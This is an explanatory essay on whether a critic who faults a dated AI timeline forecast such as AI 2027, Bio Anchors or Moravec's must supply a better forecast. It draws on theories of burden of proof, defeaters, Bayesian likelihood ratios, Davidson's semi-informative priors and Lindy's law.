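# Does refuting a dated technology forecast require a better one? Burden of proof and the demand for an alternative

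## What is a dated forecast, and what kinds of objection can it meet?

A dated technology forecast is a public statement of when a technology will arrive. Some forecasts name a year. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that machines would match human intelligence around 2010. Other forecasts spread their probability over many years. In 2020 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report, now known as "Bio Anchors", on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the report's estimate was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

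When a critic finds fault with the reasoning behind such a forecast, the forecaster often asks what date the critic would give instead. Yudkowsky (2021) imagined such an exchange between himself and Open Philanthropy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind.) His character tells the organisation to throw its model away. The organisation's character answers that anyone who reasons with probabilities has to get them from somewhere, and asks whether he has a median estimate of his own. He replies that he has never tried to make himself produce one, but admits that this is no defence, since his behaviour must imply some probabilities.

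Alexander made a similar demand in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He argues that people who claim AI progress will level off before some worrying point should either produce a model of the process or explain why they reject the simple default that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence or else let the other side's view stand. Whether a critic carries that burden depends partly on what the forecaster asserted and what the critic attacked.

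### Dates, distributions and scenarios

A point date is the simplest forecast and the easiest to get wrong. A probability distribution gives, for every date, the chance that the technology will have arrived by then, and it can reserve some probability for "never". Its median is the date by which that chance reaches 50%, and its mode is the most likely year.

A forecast's median and mode can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 15% chance of arriving in the first year, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the fourth, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the decades after that. The mode is the second year, but the median is the end of the fourth. Even for the second year, the forecaster puts the odds at four to one against arrival, so a critic who argues that the technology probably won't arrive that year agrees with the forecast.

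This difference mattered in newspaper coverage of a well-known AI forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI systems might go from automating all coding to far surpassing humans during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had by then moved his median to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, or mode, and because changing it would have been annoying. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that he had pushed his date back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that reporters had compared an old mode with new figures of a different kind, though it conceded that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028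 to December 2030, so he had pushed his forecast back, but from a later year than readers of those reports would have supposed.

Unlike a date or a distribution, a scenario describes one path in detail. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when each is unlikely. Even if a scenario uses the most likely length for every stage, it can end far from its author's most likely date. Suppose a story has five independent stages, each with a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting three. An author who chooses one year for every stage ends the story after five years. That path has a probability of only about 8%, and the most likely total is nine years, because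 on average two of the five stages last three years.

An objection to one episode in the story may therefore leave the forecast date untouched. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. AI Futures Project counted this as a miss when it graded the scenario that August, but the miss alone did not refute the scenario's timing. The same review estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

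Critics can also mistake which event a forecast is about. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people discussing "timelines" are often talking about different milestones. Critics can also overlook a forecast's conditions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government moratorium that delayed the technology would not count against the forecast. A forecaster's own view can also differ from the output of their model. In 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Finding such a mistake therefore weakens the model more than his own forecast.

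### What anyone can test before the date

If a forecaster says 60% and the technology does not arrive, the forecaster may still have been right, since a 60% forecast allows for four failures in ten. According to the guest on the podcast episode *How to Forecast the Future*, one outcome can prove a probability wrong only if the forecast was 100% and the event did not happen, or 0% and it did. The episode uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Her loss did not prove that probability wrong. A weather service issues enough forecasts for anyone to check whether rain follows about 60% of its 60% forecasts, but a new technology arrives at most once. Scoring rules can still grade the forecast afterwards, but a bad score does not refute it.

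Before the forecast date, there is no outcome to judge the forecast by. A critic can still examine its reasoning, check its inputs, and compare any early milestones with what has happened so far.

Good inputs do not guarantee a good forecast. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and as Yudkowsky notes, they did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. A wrong input is stronger evidence against a forecast than a correct input is for it, provided that the forecast still depends on that input. In November 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attacked forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes with a stated success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons that people infer from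 benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to the original *AI 2027* model, but a weaker one to the same group's forecasts since August 2026, which rely most on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

Checking a forecast against milestones can show that its date is too late as well as too early, so a fault in the model does not always mean a later date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. On its own, that pointed to a later date. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues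 (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, which weakened the test, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues still took the result as evidence that their model had predicted progress that was too slow. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put even odds on its coming before 2029.

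### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock gave the standard account of how an objection can undermine an argument without counting against its conclusion. It concerns defeasible reasoning, in which the premises give good grounds for a conclusion but further information can take those grounds away. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) describes two kinds of defeater for an argument in which P is a defeasible reason for believing Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. His example is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on it can no longer rely on its look, but has no reason to think it is some other colour, because red things look red under red light too.

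McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives an example from the news in which a reader believes a Buzzfeed report that an official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. If the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* then independently report that the official did no such thing, their reports rebut the belief. If the reader instead learns that Buzzfeed relied entirely on one anonymous source with a personal stake in the matter, this undercuts the belief. The official may well be guilty, but the Buzzfeed report is no longer much of a reason to think so.

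Yudkowsky's reply to Moravec is an undercutting objection to a forecast. Moravec had estimated the computing power of the brain, extended a graph of computing power until it reached that level, and read off the year, 2010. In an imagined dialogue set in 1988, Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. Moravec protests that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only seven years or so, but this assumes that his method is right and only the numbers are uncertain, and Yudkowsky disputes the method. He does not conclude that AI will fail to arrive in 2010, and says that for all he knows it "could totally happen". Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue in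 2021, knowing the outcome, so it shows how the objection works better than it shows that anyone could have seen the fault in 1988.

Critics can also undercut default forecasts, the simple benchmarks that people draw from a base rate, from no change or from a continued trend. Pollock holds that an inference from a general proportion to a single case has an undercutting defeater if the case also belongs to a narrower class with a different proportion. Suppose that few announced technologies arrive within five years. A critic can undercut a forecast based on that rate by pointing out that the technology in question already has a working prototype, and that technologies with prototypes have a different record. If the critic knows that record, this particular objection also provides a replacement figure.

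Pollock held that there are no other kinds of defeater. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020), an article in the Slovak journal *Filozofia*, argues that his scheme omits some important ways of attacking an argument. McGrath notes that the two kinds can overlap, because one fact can count against both the conclusion and the inference. For example, Naam's figures suggest both that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work and that AI is further from automating research than the forecasts imply. Pollock also came to accept that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright can still reduce the argument's support for its conclusion.

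The two kinds of objection should affect a reader's beliefs differently. A critic who rebuts a 60% forecast implies that the true chance is lower (or higher) than 60%, unless the forecaster had already taken the point into account. That is a rough alternative forecast, so it is fair to ask how much lower or higher. Some critics answer without being asked. Lunt thought *AI 2027* was very inaccurate and published rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, reasoning that being right later would not count without them.

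With an undercutting objection there may be no such figure to ask for. Suppose that evidence E had raised the probability of Q from its prior, P(Q), meaning the probability held before considering E, to some higher value P(Q | E). A complete undercutter U cancels the increase:

P(Q | E and U) = P(Q)

The equation does not give a value for P(Q), so readers can accept the objection in full whether or not they have other grounds for thinking the technology is close.

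Critics do not always separate the two objections. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his character calls Open Philanthropy's estimate worthless for timing and also says it is predictably too late. Open Philanthropy's character asks how a worthless estimate can be wrong in a known direction. Yudkowsky's character concedes that this is partly fair and separates his claims. He says that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and that, on his own view of AI, the dates are too late. Only the second claim commits him to a different forecast, and he acknowledges that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050.

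### Three questions that debates run together

A forecast raises three separate questions: whether the argument for it is sound, whether its conclusion is probable, and what to do about it. They are easy to tell apart when a man says it will rain this afternoon because his knee aches. His argument is poor, but rain may still be likely if he lives in Bergen and it is October. Even if the chance of rain is only 20%, he may be wise to take an umbrella, because an umbrella is light and a soaking is unpleasant.

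"Then what is your date?" is a question about how probable the conclusion is. It is fair to ask it of someone who has said that the technology will not come soon, as the people Alexander had in mind had. It does not answer someone who has said only that the forecaster's argument fails. Decisions are a separate matter, and advice about them need not depend on a median date. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but still maintains that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the technology comes later. Yudkowsky declines to name a year, and recommends a general policy that does not count on more than two years of warning.

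One invented case is enough to distinguish these questions. A research group publishes a forecast giving a certain technology a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A default forecast, based on the record of comparable technologies, gives 20%. A critic shows that the group's argument does not support its 60%, but offers no alternative figure. The group replies that nobody has published a better forecast.

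## Who bears the burden of proof when someone publishes a date?

The group's reply assumes that its forecast stands until somebody produces a better one. In the theory of argument, a claim with that advantage has a presumption in its favour, and whoever disputes it bears the burden of proof. Modern accounts usually start from the English clergyman Richard Whately, who took up both ideas in the 1830 edition of his textbook *Elements of Rhetoric*. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, quote his definition of a presumption as a position that "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", rather than a "preponderance of probability". For example, a court presumes that a defendant is innocent even if most defendants are guilty. Whately also recognised presumptions in favour of existing institutions and against anything contrary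 to prevailing opinion. Neither would protect a forecast merely because nobody had published a rival.

Presumptions can conflict. Whately imagined a reformer who wants to remove a restriction. The presumption against change counts against the reformer, who can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Whately relied on common sense to decide which presumption is stronger. In 1884 the logician Alfred Sidgwick objected that nobody outside an institution such as a court has the authority to decide. He thought that in everyday argument a demand for proof is really a request for a favour. The only penalty for refusing is that the audience stays unconvinced, which matters to a forecaster who wants to change people's minds.

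In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) defined the burden as the strength of argument that one side needs in order to persuade the other. He also separated the burden that lasts for a whole discussion from the burdens attached to single moves in it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), which he wrote with Fabrizio Macagno, illustrates this with an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if convinced that the investment would be profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money, which is what B wants, so A has the overall burden throughout. The smaller burdens move back and forth. A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise. B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A now has to respond. A answers that many other experts agree, and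 it is then B's turn to respond. B never has to show that the investment would lose money.

Walton and Macagno call a discussion a dissent when only one side has a thesis, and a dispute when each side has a thesis and must argue for it. The exchange over the invented 60% forecast is a dissent. The group made a claim, the critic showed that the group's argument does not support that claim, and the group has to respond. It cannot repair the argument by pointing out that nobody has published a better forecast. If the critic had also said that the technology will not arrive by 2030, the exchange would be a dispute, and the critic would have to give reasons too.

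Whately sometimes thought it fair to demand an alternative. He wanted opponents of Christianity to stop raising isolated difficulties and to "frame some consistent hypothesis" of how the religion could have arisen by human means. But Christianity did arise, so some account of its origin must be true, and an account with many difficulties may still have fewer than its rivals. A forecast has no agreed event to explain. The technology may arrive in any year or never, and a reader can spread belief across those possibilities without choosing one. In the same chapter of *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately called it sophistry to defend something against objections by attacking one alternative when others exist, as when defenders of absolute monarchy describe mob rule in Athens and Rome. Long before Pollock, he also warned that a conclusion may still be true after an argument for it has been refuted,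 and wrote that the refuted argument "ought merely to go for nothing".

### When a lack of evidence is evidence

Critics often say there is no evidence that a technology will arrive by a certain date, and forecasters sometimes reply that there is no evidence that it won't. Logic textbooks traditionally treat both as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, but Walton gave cases in which the reasoning is sound. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a Soviet spy, it is reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that he is not one. In another case, a customer who has lost her receipt says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but the cleaner's books have no record of it. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she left the dress, even though the cleaner can't prove that she didn't.

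Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain the difference with probabilities. Their example is a test for whether a drug is toxic. Let h be the prior probability that it is toxic, n the chance that the test detects toxicity if it is there, and l the chance that the test finds nothing if the drug is safe. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the drug is safe is

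l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

The same formula works for forecasts. Suppose a reader gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and then learns that nobody has built a prototype. Suppose also that 80% of technologies more than ten years away have no prototype. If 90% of technologies within ten years of arrival have one, the lack of a prototype is a strong objection, because it cuts the chance to 11%. If only 30% have one, the objection is almost worthless, because the chance falls only to 47%.

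How completely people have searched matters too. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if it does not mention Hatfield, the train does not stop there. Hahn and colleagues also describe a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". Smith is probably coming if everybody else has replied, but the remark is almost no evidence if nobody has. Similarly, "nobody has published a better forecast" supports the group's 60% only to the extent that capable people have tried to do better and would have published if they had succeeded. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples of the fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

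In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) give the burden of proof a smaller role outside the courts. A court has to reach a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. In a discussion, people often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief, and may not need a threshold. Walton and Macagno defend the wider use of the idea, partly because they think nobody can judge whether an argument from ignorance is fallacious without knowing who had to prove what. Hahn and Oaksford's account seems to fit percentage forecasts better. A reader cannot simply accept or reject a 60% forecast, and needs a starting probability and some idea of how far the evidence should move it.

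### How sceptical should a reader be at the start?

In the imagined 1988 conversation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's character tells Moravec that people are bad at predicting anything more than two or three years ahead. Moravec objects that this would count against every prediction, and predicts that the Sun will rise in the east in four years' time. Yudkowsky's character then limits his point to what is new and unfamiliar. He says that anyone who claims to foresee a novel aspect of the far future has "a significant burden of prior skepticism to overcome". He thinks that "AGI eventually" meets this burden, since human brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it, but not that a date for AGI does. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would come in 1945 and 1903. Some expected them decades too early, and others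 thought they were fifty years away when they were two.

This scepticism applies to late dates as much as to early ones. A critic who says AGI is at least fifty years off is also predicting when a novel development will happen. Yudkowsky's argument supports a wide distribution, but it does not establish how much of that distribution should fall before 2036 or before 2100.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the scepticism about forecasts like his own. He put the chance that transformative AI would arrive at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Transformative AI meant, roughly, systems that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. People often called such figures too wild, and he had once reacted that way himself. He suggested that this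 reaction usually means some simple but relevant way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from all the other start-ups. The simple view provides a prior, and the burden of proof is the distance between that prior and the claim.

Karnofsky went through several such views. The harshest concerns his further claim that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is about as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years it is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it is now at its very beginning, when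 important events are more likely. If it will begin to spread across the galaxy within the next thousand centuries, the chance that it begins in any given one is about 1 in 1,000. His claim was still about a hundred times higher than that, as he acknowledged, and he relied on other signs that this century is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

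Economic growth gives a milder reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and transformative AI might mean 100% a year or more. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable ground for scepticism, especially about dates before 2036, but replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history. One Open Philanthropy report extrapolated that acceleration and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though Karnofsky did not want to put much weight on the extrapolation. Another, which defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

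He also considered the complaint that people have always said AI would arrive soon. A third Open Philanthropy report found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" with narrow uses. Karnofsky concluded that the record contained one period of excessive optimism rather than a long series of failed forecasts, and that this was not enough to place a heavy burden of proof on careful new estimates. He disclosed that his own organisation had produced all these reports.

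### Counting the years of failure

His remaining prior came from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021). Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky gives 13% by 2060.

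The method extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating whether the Sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster expects it to succeed with probability p. Every failure lowers the estimate, and in Davidson's preferred version the chance for the next year, after n failures, is 1/(1/p + n). The chance that the next year also fails is therefore

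(1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p + n)

To find the chance that m years in a row fail, multiply m fractions of this kind, with n rising by one each time. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (1/p − 1 + n)/(1/p − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success within m years is what remains:

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

With p = 1/300, 65 failed years and 15 years to go, the probability is 15/379, or about 4%. Davidson counts 64 failed years to the end of 2020 and 16 more to the end of 2036, and gets 4.2%.

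The forecast depends almost entirely on p. Laplace's rule sets p at 1/2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected that value because it would also have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. He looked for a better one using several reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. He first listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he took 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, and developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that they suggested a value below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

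Davidson's 8% is higher than 4% mainly because he counted trials by growth in research and computing power as well as by years. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total AI research, or in the computing power used to develop AI, the years to 2036 contain many more trials than earlier years did. He gave equal initial weight to time, research and computing power, and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His plausible range for 2036 ran from 1% to 18%.

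A commenter on the forum post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that no clear event counts as a "first trial", and called the prior useless. Davidson partly anticipates this in his report, arguing that nobody has to believe literally in separate trials, because other ways of modelling the process give similar results when the inputs are similar. Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had tried to guard against this too by capping p at about 1/100, so that the method would not predict an implausible number of transformative inventions when applied to every field at once.

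The method's larger limitation is that it ignores how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them too low. With 70 failed years and ten to go, the formula with p = 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. That figure reflects six more years of failure but nothing that AI systems learned to do in those years.

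### Lindy's law

Alexander instead places the burden of proof on people who expect AI progress to level off before it reaches some frightening level. He points out in Astral Codex Ten that many people have expected other trends to flatten years too soon. When nobody understands a trend, he assumes by default that it will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

He explains it with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have had to arrive in the last tiny fraction of its cycle. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. The assumption is that the visitor has arrived at a random moment. Suppose a trend is t years old, and the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The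 trend will end within s more years only if that fraction is at least t/(t + s), and the probability of that is

s / (t + s)

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and the distribution gives it a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two more years. The median remaining life is seven years. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the mean is infinite, because very long lives are likely enough to pull it up without limit.

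Lindy's law does not always put the burden of proof where Alexander does. Suppose the frightening level is three years away at the current pace. The chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts that long is 7/10, so the burden falls on anyone who says it won't. If the level is 14 years away, the chance is only 7/21, or one in three, and the burden falls on the forecaster. It shifts when the number of years to the level exceeds the age of the trend. Forecasters who expect AGI in two or three years can therefore claim more support from Lindy's law than those who expect it in the 2040s.

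Davidson's rule and Lindy's law have the same form. If 1/p − 1 were zero, his formula would be m/(n + m), which is Lindy's law. With p = 1/300, his rule treats AGI as if people had already failed to build it for 299 years before 1956. In both formulas, a longer past makes a change in the near future less likely. Davidson applies this to the arrival of AGI, so a long history without AGI helps the sceptic. Alexander applies it to the end of a trend, so a long-running trend helps the forecaster. Both defaults can be right at once. To get from a continuing trend to a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs to know how far along the trend AGI lies, which neither formula provides.

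Alexander has also used Lindy's law to estimate when something new will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think that AGI will need a discovery as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer is nine years old, so Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of another such discovery within three years. Alexander presents this as a reason not to feel safe. But each year without a discovery lengthens the expected wait for one and also makes the existing trend look more durable.

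### Where to start the clock

Both rules require someone to choose a starting date. Davidson tested several, and his results for the chance of AGI by 2036 show when the choice matters:

| Start of the effort | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The year 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650 is when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even start at 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. Davidson replies that a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weighted each year by its progress, the 5000 BC figure for p = 1/300 rose from 0.22%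 to 3.1%. Apart from that extreme, the starting date makes little difference when p is small, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few more decades of failure.

Lindy's law has no p, so its estimate depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander admits that his choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and his own list of landmarks includes other possible starting points. If the trend began with the first models that reason step by step, in 2024, it is two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. That chance is 33% counting from the first chatbots in 2022, 18% from the transformer in 2017, and 11% from the start of modern deep learning in 2010. A critic and a forecaster could therefore both accept Lindy's law and still disagree about the chance by a factor of four or five.

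It is also debatable whether to measure a trend's length in years or in orders of magnitude. In a talk published by the conference series AI Engineer, a speaker proposed that AI trends should by default be expected to continue for as many orders of magnitude as they already have, unless the inputs change significantly. For a steady exponential, this gives the same answer as counting years. If growth is speeding up, the same number of orders of magnitude takes less time, so the trend may end sooner than a count of years would suggest.

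Alexander himself questions what a Pareto distribution means for AI. The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking about a trend when it has become impressive or alarming. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a related point about the wait for AGI. If the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, half of all those who ever ask it will do so within the last doubling before AGI arrives. A typical questioner should then expect AGI sooner than a simple count of years implies.

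Another objection is that easy discoveries come first, so the next paradigm should take longer to find than the last. Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI systems will soon contribute to the research. That may be true, but it is a claim about how AI research works, and Lindy's law was meant for people who make no such claims.

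Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, shows how much such knowledge can matter. Predicting in 1995 that the doubling would continue was a confident forecast, yet it seems natural to put the burden of proof on whoever expected it to stop. The trend was then thirty years old, so Lindy's law would have given even odds that it would last beyond 2025. But a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, so an engineer could make a better estimate of when the trend had to end, using the size of an atom and the rate of shrinking. AI has no limit that anyone can calculate so easily. A critic who thinks a limit exists has to say what it is or accept some default, though not necessarily one that starts in 2019.

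### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics about AGI often appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised. Probability theory gives the maxim a precise meaning. A claim's odds after some evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A claim is extraordinary if its prior odds are very low, and evidence is extraordinary if its likelihood ratio is very high.

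By this measure, Karnofsky's forecasts were less extraordinary than they sounded. Going from Davidson's 8% by 2036 to Karnofsky's 10% requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Going from 13% to 50% by 2060 requires 6.7, and going from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 requires 8. Ordinary evidence can be that strong. By contrast, raising the probability that this is the most important century from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 15% requires evidence about 18,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who uses the maxim against a forecast therefore needs to say which prior makes that forecast extraordinary. "AGI would change everything" is not a prior, although Davidson's class of transformative developments is one attempt to turn it into one.

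The maxim also applies to people who change their minds. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten years. Both forecasts concern the same year, and the odds against arrival by then have fallen from 4:1 to even. The evidence the forecaster saw in between must have been at least four times as probable if AGI was coming by that year as if it was not. A critic can fairly ask what that evidence was without offering a date of their own.

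In the invented case, the record of comparable technologies gives 20% and the research group claims 60%, so the group's evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 6. If the critic shows that the group's argument carries no weight, the ratio is 1 and the probability goes back to 20%. The critic does not have to supply that figure, because the default forecast already provides it. The group can still argue that its technology belongs with a faster class of inventions, but it then has to defend that choice.

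## Can a forecast be shown wrong without a rival to compare it with?

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and some philosophers and statisticians conclude from this that evidence can count against a forecast only relative to another forecast. If they are right, the research group in the invented case has a point when it replies that nobody has published a better forecast. Others think that a forecast, like any statistical model, can fail a test without a competitor.

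### Evidence as a comparison

Multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio, as in the test of extraordinary claims, is the odds form of Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The formula comes from writing the ordinary version of the rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), once for each hypothesis and dividing one by the other. This cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. The evidence's effect on the odds therefore depends only on how much more probable it was under one hypothesis than under the other.

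Suppose the research group gave some milestone a 10% chance of occurring by the end of 2027, while the default forecast gave it 2%. If the milestone occurs, the likelihood ratio is 10/2, or 5, in the group's favour, so a reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the group's by five to one. A critic who looked at the group's forecast alone might still count it as a failure, because it put the odds at nine to one against. If the milestone does not occur, the ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and the reader's view should hardly change. If the rival forecast had instead been 40%, the milestone's occurrence would favour the rival by four to one.

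The philosopher Ian Hacking turned this comparison into a "law of likelihood", by which evidence supports one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists go further and hold that statisticians should ask only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are objective. The statistician Richard Royall, one of the most prominent likelihoodists, denied that observations can be evidence about a single hypothesis. Published forecasts suit this approach unusually well because anyone can look up the probability a forecaster gave to a milestone.

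The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, explains why a theory that gives only probabilities has to be compared with a rival. If a theory implies that something cannot happen and it happens, the theory is false. But if the theory implies only that something is improbable, its happening does not show that the theory is probably false. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack is 1 in 52, and someone who draws it has no reason to suspect the pack. Sober also imagines 3,800 spins of a roulette wheel on which double zero comes up 100 times, exactly as often as expected. The probability of that precise sequence is about 1 in 10²⁰¹, yet the result gives no reason to doubt that the wheel is fair. The same applies to a detailed scenario of the next five years, since any particular course of events is very improbable beforehand.

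Sober also rejects the weaker claim that an improbable event must lower a theory's probability even slightly, using an example of Royall's. A man has two urns, one with 2% white balls and the other with 0.0001%. His valet brings him one, and he draws a ball to test whether it is the 2% urn. The ball is white. This draw is 20,000 times as probable from the 2% urn as from the other, so it strongly supports the hypothesis that he has the 2% urn, even though that hypothesis gave it a probability of only 2%.

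Sober was criticizing the intelligent-design movement, whose members argued that complex organs are very improbable if evolution is true, but did not work out how probable those organs would be if a designer had made them. A critic who lists a forecaster's misses can make the same mistake. A forecaster who missed five times in ten might still have beaten a default forecast, which might have missed eight of the same ten. Sober makes an exception for theories that rule out an observation completely, as forecasts of 0% or 100% do.

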